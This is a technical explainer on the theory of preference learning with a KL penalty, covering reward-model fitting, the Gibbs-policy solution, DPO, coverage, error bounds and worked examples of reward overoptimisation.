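# Exploration, Optimism and Pessimism in Preference Learning with a KL Penalty

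## What does preference training with a KL penalty optimise, and what does the learner know?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which are easier to recognise than to specify. In its standard form, developers collect a finite set of these judgements, fit a reward model (a network that scores any response) to them, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

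The score is only an estimate, and it can be far off for responses unlike those that people compared. Training that pushes hard for high scores can steer the model towards those responses. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from the starting model. Theorists have proposed two further corrections: lowering the scores of responses whose quality is uncertain from the data (pessimism) or, when new data keep arriving, raising them (optimism). Researchers disagree about how much either correction helps. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors learned from a fixed dataset. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the penalty, the uncorrected estimate can be good enough.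 Much of the difference between such results comes from their different goals and assumptions about the penalty's strength.

### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers to teach it to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. In the last step, the language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the final step. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Lambert notes that in most of the popular datasets for methods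 that train directly on preferences, a strong language model picks the winner instead of a person. The mathematics is the same whether the judge is a person or a model.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. The learner receives the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, but no score for either response and no measure of how strong the preference was.

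In this literature, a policy is a language model, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x. Theorists usually treat the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, acts once, gets feedback and moves on to an unrelated context.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a true reward r*(x, y), and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

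P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r*(x, y₁)) / [exp(r*(x, y₁)) + exp(r*(x, y₂))] = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip, and a difference of 0.5 gives 62%. Theorists mostly put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and on that scale even the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time, so a single choice is a noisy signal. The model also rules out some patterns of choice, such as circular preferences, that no reward can represent.

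Fitting the reward model means finding the function r̂ under which the recorded choices were most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with the sum running over the n comparisons. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on this loss.

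The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding a constant, such as 5, to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of those responses unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a prompt's best responses are good or only less bad than the others. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift does not change the optimal policy under the KL penalty either.

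Missing comparisons are a more serious problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that choices support meaningful conclusions only about items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If nobody compared one kind of response with another, the data don't determine the difference in reward between them, and the reward model extrapolates.

Even where comparisons exist, a few of them give only a rough estimate. Suppose the true gap in score between two responses is 0.5 and ten people compare them. About one time in five, eight or more people will pick the better response, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap will then be at least log(8/2) ≈ 1.39, nearly three times the true gap. If all ten agree, the estimate is infinite unless something bounds the scores. A neural network pools evidence across similar responses, which helps more the more similar the responses are.

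### The penalised objective and its exact solution

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, usually the model at the end of instruction tuning, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree. The order of the arguments matters: in this direction, Lambert explains, the penalty is large when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. Dropping a response that the reference often gives costs much less.

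The training objective is expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J_β(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference in pursuit of reward. Notation for this coefficient varies between papers. Wu and colleagues write it as 1/η, while Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as η and use β for something else.

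The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Both terms of J_β are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into minimising

E_{y∼π}[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Now define a new policy

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

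The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_r into the expression above leaves KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π, and it is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r, which is called the Gibbs policy. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change π_r, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

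In a small example, one prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. At β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.6 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.733 for A, 0.3 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.495 for B and 0.1 × e^1 ≈ 0.272 for C. They add up to about 1.5, so the Gibbs policy gives A 49% of the time, B 33% and C 18%, which is a mild shift towards the better responses. At β = 0.1, the exponents are ten times larger, so the weights become 4.4, 44.5 and 2,203, and the policy gives C 97.8% of the time.

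Wu and colleagues show that, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, no Gibbs policy can raise or lower the probability of any response by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

This holds for any reward function, accurate or not. With the true reward r* in the formula, the result is the best policy under the penalised objective. The learner has only an estimate, r̂, and may use the Gibbs policy for r̂ without correcting for uncertainty. Theorists call this greedy sampling. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. So developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which samples responses, scores each by r̂(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], and adjusts the policy in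 small steps.

### How DPO skips the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, turns the Gibbs formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The intractable last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the maximum-likelihood loss becomes

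L_DPO(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

A language model can compute every probability in this expression, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a sampling loop. They still need a frozen copy of the reference model to supply the probabilities π_ref. We can check the expression on the three-response example. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy multiplies C's probability by 9.78 and B's by 0.066, and 0.1 × (log 9.78 − log 0.066) comes to 0.5, which is the reward gap between C and B.

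Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, encoded in the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this encoding can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO simplifies the engineering, but it learns from the same finite set of comparisons as a separate reward model would, so it can't resolve what those comparisons leave uncertain.

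### Coverage

How much a dataset reveals about a policy depends on how often it contains the kind of response that the policy gives. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient. For comparisons between responses drawn from π_ref, it is

C(π) = E_{y∼π}[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

the average ratio of the two probabilities under π. The reference policy itself scores 1, and a higher coefficient means that the learner needs more comparisons to judge the policy well. In the example, the Gibbs policy at β = 1 has a coefficient of 1.09. At β = 0.1 the coefficient is 0.978²/0.1 plus two negligible terms, or 9.57. A policy that always answered C would score 10, and one that always answered A would score 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

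Under a single-policy coverage guarantee, the number of comparisons needed grows with the coefficient of the one good policy the learner is competing with. Under an all-policy guarantee, it grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies the learner might output. For a learner competing with "always A", the relevant coefficient is 1.67 in the first case and 10 in the second. The difference is much larger for real text. If the reference gave C one time in a million, "always C" would have a coefficient of a million, and a language model's possible outputs include many strings far rarer than that.

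Papers define this coefficient differently, which can make two theorems look further apart than they are. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence. For a fixed set of prompts, this is the square root of Huang and colleagues' coefficient, so 9.57 becomes 3.09. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses the largest ratio instead of the average, which gives 9.78.

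### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

In the offline setting, all comparisons are collected before policy training starts, and both responses in each pair are usually assumed to come from the reference policy. If r̂ overrates a response that rarely appears in the dataset, there are no new comparisons that could correct the error.

In the online setting, the model's own responses are labelled as it learns. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol in rounds. In each round, a prompt arrives, the current policy produces two responses, a person or another model picks the better one, and the learner adds the pair to the dataset and computes a new policy from all the data so far. Several algorithms, including the paper's own, draw the second response from the reference policy instead. Companies have run a slower version of this loop. Xiong and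 colleagues cite developers who retrained roughly every week and used each new model to collect the next batch of comparisons from crowdworkers. Coverage changes with the policy, so an overrated response that the model starts to favour soon appears in a comparison, but a response that the model never produces is not tested this way.

Pessimism is the classical correction for the offline setting. The learner scores each response by a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data, which penalises uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues do this by subtracting an uncertainty term from r̂, large enough that the result is below the true reward with high probability.

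Optimism is the online counterpart of pessimism. The learner scores each response by a high estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data, which leads it to favour responses whose rewards are uncertain. For instance, the algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus to the estimated reward in every round and then computes the next policy from the raised scores.

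### Two yardsticks

Theorems about these methods bound a suboptimality gap, the value of a comparison policy minus the value of the learned one. In online results, regret is the sum of these gaps over the rounds. Papers define "value" in two ways. Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use J_β with the true reward, so the value includes a penalty for the policy's distance from the reference. Huang and colleagues use the expected true reward alone, J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r*(x, y)]. The two definitions can rank the same policies in opposite orders, as the three-response example shows.

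| Policy | Chance of C | True reward J | KL from reference | J_β at β = 1 | J_β at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Gibbs, β = 1 | 18% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.405 | 0.440 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.1 | 97.8% | 0.99 | 2.17 | −1.177 | 0.772 |
| Always C | 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.303 | 0.770 |

"Always C" has the highest true reward of any policy. With the KL penalty included, it is the worst of the four policies at β = 1 but only 0.002 below the optimum at β = 0.1.

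The derivation of the Gibbs policy gives an exact formula for the penalised gap. If π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward, then J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*). *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* proves the same identity for problems with many steps. By this measure, a learner succeeds by matching π*, whether or not π* earns much reward. A strong penalty makes π* easy to approach. The reference policy, which has learned nothing from the comparisons, is within 0.035 of the optimum at β = 1, compared with 0.40 away at β = 0.1.

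A bound on the gap in penalised value also gives a bound on the gap in true reward. For any comparison policy π, the gap in true reward is at most the penalised gap plus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Against "always C", the extra term is 2.3 at β = 1, which makes the bound useless for rewards between 0 and 1, but only 0.023 at β = 0.01. Xie and colleagues therefore remark that bounds on penalised value can serve as bounds on true reward when β is small enough. However, exp(1/β) grows very quickly as β shrinks, so a theorem whose error grows with that factor gives a weak guarantee at the same small values of β that keep the extra term small.

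Whether to judge a learner by penalised or true reward depends on what the penalty is for. Rafailov and colleagues say it is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to preserve the variety of its responses. Someone who values that variety for its own sake should count the penalty as part of the goal, but true reward is the fairer test for someone who wants only protection from a faulty reward model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes a common mixture of the two measures, which compares the learner with the best penalised policy but counts only the unpenalised cost.

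## How does an error in the learned reward reach the final policy?

Training maximises the learned reward r̂, but both measures of the result use the true reward r*. The error on one response is Δ(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y), which is positive where the reward model overrates the response and negative where it underrates it. The effect of these errors depends on their average over the comparison policy's responses and their average over the trained policy's responses, so an error on a response that neither policy gives does no harm.

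### Underestimates and overestimates

Take any comparison policy π, and let π̂ be the Gibbs policy of r̂. By construction, no policy has a higher penalised value than π̂ when r̂ supplies the reward, so π̂ does at least as well as π on that score. Now replace r̂ with r*. The KL terms stay the same, and each policy's value changes only by the average error on its own responses. This gives

J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

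The gap between the comparison policy π and the learned policy π̂ is at most how much the learned reward r̂ underestimates the true reward on π's responses, plus how much it overestimates the true reward on π̂'s responses. Xiong and colleagues give the exact gap, which is this sum minus β KL(π ‖ π̂). The bound also holds without a KL penalty if π̂ maximises r̂.

The overestimate is the more dangerous of the two. A comparison policy such as π* depends on the true reward and not on which comparisons are in the dataset, so if the reward model is too high about as often as it is too low, the errors on that policy's responses largely cancel. They don't cancel for π̂, because it was trained to make r̂ high, and r̂ is high both where responses are good and where Δ is positive. In statistical terms, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the error and the policy it is averaged over depend on the same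 data, so the usual tools for bounding an average under a fixed distribution don't apply.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all with a true reward of 0.5, and the reference gives each equally often. Suppose also that the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average error under the reference is close to zero. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response picks one that the reward model overrates by about 0.32 on average, although it is no better than the others. The Gibbs policy's average overestimate is between these two. For normal errors with variance σ², it is about σ²/β, or 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1.

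Pessimism removes the overestimate, and optimism removes the underestimate. The rest of this section is about what happens when the learner uses neither.

### From reference samples to another policy

If the comparisons are between responses from π_ref, the reward model is most accurate, on average, for responses like those. The decomposition needs its accuracy under π and π̂. One can convert one kind of average into the other by reweighting each response by how much more often the new policy gives it:

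E_π[|Δ|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) × |Δ|].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The mean square of π/π_ref under the reference is the coverage coefficient C(π), so

E_π[|Δ|] ≤ √C(π) × √E_ref[Δ²].

Suppose the root-mean-square error on reference samples is 0.01 and the policy has a coverage coefficient of 100. The average error under that policy is then at most √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The error reaches this bound if the reward model is exactly right except on one response, which the reference gives 1% of the time and the model overrates by 0.1. The root-mean-square error on reference samples is then √(0.01 × 0.1²) = 0.01. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of 100 and an average error of 0.1, ten times the error measured on reference samples.

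Applying the bound to both parts of the decomposition gives a gap of at most (√C(π) + √C(π̂)) times the root-mean-square error. The coefficient C(π) measures single-policy coverage, and we can choose a comparison policy π for which it is modest. We don't know C(π̂) before training, so a guarantee needs all-policy coverage to account for every policy that training might produce.

The mean squared error on reference samples typically falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so its square root and this bound on the gap fall as 1/√n. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier proofs of this kind, which use the largest probability ratio instead of the square root of the average ratio. In those proofs, a gap of ε requires about C²/ε²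 samples, where C is the largest ratio.

Probability ratios can overstate the error, because a reward model also generalises. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison between two common responses also provides information about a rare one with similar features. Xiong and colleagues formalise this for linear rewards. They divide the error on a new pair of responses by the error on the dataset, and bound the ratio by a quantity that is large only when the features of the two new responses differ in a direction that the dataset's comparisons seldom covered. By this measure, a response that the reference almost never gives can still have a well-estimated reward. The guarantee requires the reward to be linear in those features.

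### Why the penalty squares the error

The argument so far adds the worst cases of the underestimate and the overestimate, as if the two were separate quantities. When the comparison policy is π*, the Gibbs policy of the true reward, this ignores most of the benefit of the KL penalty. In that case the two terms sum to E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ], the same error averaged under two policies. The policies differ only because of the error, so if the error is small relative to β, the policies are nearly the same and the two averages are nearly equal.

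To see how much is left, move from the true reward to the learned one in small steps. Let r_s = r* + sΔ, so that s = 0 gives the true reward and s = 1 the learned one, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy of r_s. Differentiating the Gibbs formula shows that log π_s(y | x) changes at the rate (Δ(x, y) − E_{π_s}[Δ])/β. Overrated responses gain probability as s grows, at a rate proportional to how overrated they are. The average error therefore rises at the rate

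d/ds E_{π_s}[Δ] = Var_{π_s}(Δ)/β,

where Var is the variance across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

The effect on the true penalised value follows from the fact that π_s is the best policy for r_s. At a maximum, a tiny change of policy has no first-order effect, so moving along the path leaves the penalised value under r_s unchanged to first order. The true value differs from that one by −s E_{π_s}[Δ], so it falls at the rate s Var_{π_s}(Δ)/β. Adding up the losses from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

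J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = ∫₀¹ (s/β) Var_{π_s}(Δ) ds ≤ (1/β) E_{π_γ}[Δ²]

for some γ between 0 and 1. The policy π_γ is an intermediate Gibbs policy, built from a blend of the true and learned rewards.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the inequality into this literature. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a cleaner proof that ends in an exact formula, (γ/β) Var_{π_γ}(Δ). A constant shift in Δ is harmless because it does not change the variance. As a check, the variance in the 1,000-response example stays at about σ² along the path, so the gap is σ²/(2β), or 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. This agrees with the exact decomposition, where the overestimate alone was twice as large and the term −β KL(π* ‖ π̂) removes half of it.

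The square comes from the curvature of the KL term. Without a penalty, expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy puts all its weight on one response, and a small error can change which response that is. The KL term makes the objective curved and nearly flat around its maximum at π*, so the loss near π* grows with the square of the distance from it. An error Δ moves the log-probabilities by about Δ/β, and the curvature is proportional to β, so the loss is about β × (Δ/β)² = Δ²/β.

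An example with two responses shows both regimes. Suppose the reference policy gives each response with probability 1/2, one response has a true reward higher by δ, and the reward model swaps their rewards, so that each score is off by δ. The formula derived from the Gibbs policy then gives a penalised gap of exactly δ tanh(δ/(2β)).

| Penalty | Gap when scores are off by 0.02 | Gap when scores are off by 0.01 |
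|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.0152 | 0.0046 |
| None | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |

At β = 1 and β = 0.1, halving the error reduces the gap to a quarter of its size. With no penalty, halving the error only halves the gap. At β = 0.01, the reduction is between these two because the errors are about the size of β. With the penalty, the gap scales with the square of the error only while the error is small compared with β.

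If the mean squared error under π_γ falls as 1/n, the bound on the penalised gap does too, so making the gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times as many.

### How far a Gibbs policy can be from the reference

The squared-error bound refers to π_γ, but the comparisons came from π_ref, so coverage is again a problem. Here the KL penalty limits the mismatch to the factor of exp(1/β) mentioned earlier. By the Gibbs formula, the ratio of a Gibbs policy's probability of a response to the reference's is exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). With rewards between 0 and 1, the numerator is between 1 and exp(1/β), and so is Z(x), which averages the same exponential over the reference's responses. The ratio is therefore between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). Any two Gibbs policies are each within that factor of the reference, so they are within exp(2/β) of each other. Wu and colleagues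 stress that no similar bound holds without the penalty. The best policy is then usually deterministic, and the probability ratio between two deterministic policies can be infinite.

The blended reward behind π_γ is also between 0 and 1, so the limit applies to π_γ. A variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any constant, and no response counts for more than exp(1/β) times its weight under the reference. Hence

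J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) exp(1/β) Var_ref(Δ).

Comparisons measure this variance, because when both responses in a pair come from the reference, the mean squared error in the predicted difference between their rewards is 2 Var_ref(Δ). Zhao and colleagues prove that for the maximum-likelihood estimate this error is at most of order log(N)/n, where N is the number of candidate reward functions or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate it closely. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because the logistic curve flattens and large differences in reward become hard to tell apart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is a constant.

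| β | Largest ratio to the reference, exp(1/β) | Largest ratio between two Gibbs policies, exp(2/β) | Root-mean-square error on reference samples that guarantees a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000003 |

Since the squared error falls as 1/n, the last column implies that the same guarantee takes about 81,000 times as many comparisons at β = 0.1 as at β = 1, and 3.6 billion times as many at β = 0.05. The rate is 1/n at every β, but the constant can be so large that the rate is irrelevant for any dataset people could collect.

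These are worst cases. A probability can't exceed one, so a policy can multiply a response's probability by at most one over its reference probability. The ratio can get near 22,026 only for responses rarer than about one in 22,000. In the earlier three-response example, the largest ratio at β = 0.1 was 9.78. But a language model has an enormous number of such rare responses, and a reward model could overrate any of them.

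The two bounds are closer when the ratio is smaller. Suppose the root-mean-square error is again 0.01 and no relevant policy gives any response more than 100 times as often as the reference does. At β = 0.1, the squared-error bound is 10 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.1, while the older bound, from the decomposition with Cauchy-Schwarz, is up to 0.2. If more data halve the error, the bounds become 0.025 and 0.1. At β = 0.01 and the original error, the squared-error bound is 1, so the older bound is better. The squared-error bound also depends on the largest ratio, while the older one depends only on the average, because applying Cauchy-Schwarz to a squared error would introduce the error's fourth power.

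### The 1/n rate and the coverage it requires

Putting the squared error and the ratio limit together gives a guarantee for a fixed dataset with no correction for uncertainty. In the version that Wu and colleagues prove, the number of comparisons that guarantees a penalised gap of ε is

n = (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) × C × log(N/δ)/ε,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C compares the reference policy with the policies that collected the data and equals 1 when they are the same. With a thousand candidate reward functions and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.01 takes about 120,000 comparisons at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the formula gives about 8 × 10¹³.

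Zhao and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by collecting data in two stages and assuming a different kind of coverage. Their coefficient, D², measures how much two candidate reward functions can differ on a single response, relative to how much they differ on average, after removing any constant shift for the prompt. It is the largest possible ratio of their squared difference on any response the reference can give to their average squared difference on reference samples. If D² is small, two candidates that agree on typical reference samples cannot disagree much on any response. The condition concerns reward functions instead of policies, but it covers every possible response, so it is a form of all-policy coverage.

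The method first collects m comparisons between reference responses, fits a reward model and computes its Gibbs policy. It then collects n more comparisons between responses from that policy, refits the reward model on all the data and outputs the new Gibbs policy. It adds no exploration bonus and no uncertainty penalty. The first stage only has to bring the reward error below β on every response. From then on, the first-stage policy and every intermediate policy π_γ are within a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55 of each other, however small β is. Leaving out constants and a factor of log N, this requires

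m ≈ D²/β² and n ≈ 1/(βε).

Coverage affects only m, which does not depend on ε, so a smaller ε does not increase the number of comparisons needed for coverage. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each of the two stages needs about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring the omitted factors. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under a condition on policies, where C is the largest probability ratio among policies within a KL divergence of 2/β from the reference. This bound requires about C/(βε) comparisons, or about a million for C = 100 and the same β and ε.

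Whether D² is likely to be small depends on the class of reward functions. For rewards that are linear in d features, D² can be as low as order d if the reference spreads its responses well over the feature space. A flexible class may contain two functions that differ on only one rare response. If the reference gives that response with probability p, D² is about 1/p or more, which is as bad as the probability ratios it was meant to replace. Neural reward models are flexible, and Zhao and colleagues don't estimate D² for one. Their experiments use synthetic data with five possible responses and a uniform reference, which makes coverage easy. In these experiments, the two-stage method ended with a much smaller gap than using the same number of comparisons from the reference alone.

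The lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the 1/(βε) term by more than a constant factor. The proof uses M equally likely prompts with two responses each. One response is better by a small amount c, and the learner has to find out which one separately for every prompt. A comparison favours the better response only slightly more than half the time, so each prompt takes about 1/c² comparisons. When c is small compared with β, not knowing which response is better lowers the penalised value by about c²/β. For this loss to equal ε, c² must be about βε, so the total is about M/(βε) comparisons. When ε is large compared with β, the loss is about c itself, and the total is the familiar M/ε². The theorem combines the two cases and shows that, for any β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, the learner needs at least the smaller of these totals, up to a constant factor. In the proof, the fast 1/(βε)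 rate applies when ε is below β/64, which is about 0.0016 at β = 0.1.

In this construction the coefficient D² is of order M, although no policy can give a response more than twice as often as the uniform reference does. In the linear case, D² can be modest while the probability ratios are very large. Zhao and colleagues note that neither kind of coverage implies the other, so a theorem that assumes one may not apply to a problem that has only the other.

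All these rates also assume that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyses linear reward models when the true reward is not linear. Its bound for training with a reward model has an extra term proportional to the mismatch, and more data do not shrink this term. The squared-error formula still applies because it holds for any r̂, but Δ no longer tends to zero.

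The 1/n rate does not hold for true reward. The conversion adds a KL term, so the bound becomes V/β + βK, where V is the mean squared error under the intermediate policy and K is the KL divergence of the comparison policy from the reference. Lowering β shrinks βK but raises V/β. Even if V stayed the same as β fell, the best choice would be β = √(V/K), which gives a bound of 2√(VK). For "always C" in the three-response example, K is 2.3, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.03 at β ≈ 0.007. The bound is proportional to the root-mean-square error, not its square, so it falls only as 1/√n.

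## Why can a KL-penalised policy still go wrong?

The bounds in the last section limit how much a policy can lose from reward error, but they don't show that a trained policy ever loses that much. A few small examples show that it can, and how much of this risk a KL penalty removes.

### A single misleading comparison

Without a penalty, a single comparison can make the policy choose a worse response. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider a prompt with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response wins that one comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the maximum-likelihood fit puts its score infinitely far above the first response's, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the third response, earning a true reward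 of 0 instead of 1.

More comparisons don't help if nearly all of them are again between the first two responses. Zhu and colleagues let each of n comparisons involve the third response with probability 1/n. Whatever n is, at least 37% of datasets then contain exactly one such comparison, and the third response wins it in 27% of those. So the chance of losing the full reward stays at about 10%. The example depends on the third response becoming rarer as the dataset grows, because with a fixed sampling distribution the estimate would converge to the true reward. Language models resemble this example because they can always produce responses that a given dataset contains once or not at all.

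Bounding the scores rules out an infinite score but doesn't remove the problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), an earlier paper by the same three people, gives an example with four responses, a linear reward and bounded weights. All but one of the comparisons are between two poor responses. The other is between a poor response and a much better one, and the poor response wins 27% of the time. When it does, the fit usually gives a poor response the highest score. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n, where the true rewards lie between −1 and 0.1.

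The 2023 paper proves that pessimism prevents the failure in this example. It also suggests that penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point could have a similar effect, by keeping the policy where data are plentiful. A KL penalty can't do this if a score is infinite, because the Gibbs policy then gives that response with certainty at every β. The penalty is more likely to work if all scores lie between 0 and 1.

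### A bad response that nobody compared

Huang and colleagues built an example in which the penalised policy fails even though the scores lie between 0 and 1. It has one prompt and four responses, called safe, good, bad and useless. With n = 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives the safe response 50% of the time, the useless one 49%, and the good and bad ones 0.5% each. The true rewards are 0.5 for safe, 1 for good, and 0 for bad and useless. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the scores of good and bad.

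A hundred comparisons contain 200 sampled responses, so the probability that neither rare response appears is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so no method could tell which is correct from this dataset, and the learner may pick the wrong one. But the data cover the safe response well. The policy "always safe" has a coverage coefficient of only 2 and a reward of 0.5, so a learner should be able to get a reward close to 0.5.

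The table gives the Gibbs policy when the learner has picked the wrong reward function.

| Policy | Safe | Bad | Useless | KL from reference | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 49% | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| β = 1 | 61.8% | 1.0% | 36.8% | 0.03 | 0.319 | 0.313 |
| β = 0.5 | 71.9% | 2.0% | 25.9% | 0.12 | 0.379 | 0.362 |
| β = 0.2 | 83.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 0.59 | 0.517 | 0.416 |
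| β = 0.1 | 40.1% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 2.75 | 0.797 | 0.201 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 5.25 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Lowering β helps at first because the policy drops the useless response. Below about β = 0.2, the policy moves to the bad response instead. At β = 0.1 the policy is overoptimised, with three times the reference policy's learned reward but a lower true reward than before training.

A large β avoids the bad response but causes a different loss. At β = 1 the policy still gives the useless response 37% of the time, although the reward model correctly scores the safe one 0.5 higher. Theorists call this kind of loss "bias". It counts as a loss only if we judge the policy by true reward. The gap in penalised value is the difference between the last two columns, because Z is the same for both reward functions. That gap is 0.006 at β = 1, compared with 0.6 at β = 0.1.

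The best compromise in this example is β ≈ 0.22, which loses only 0.08 of true reward compared with "always safe". For general n, setting β = 1/log n loses about 1/√n, so the one-prompt example doesn't show that every β fails.

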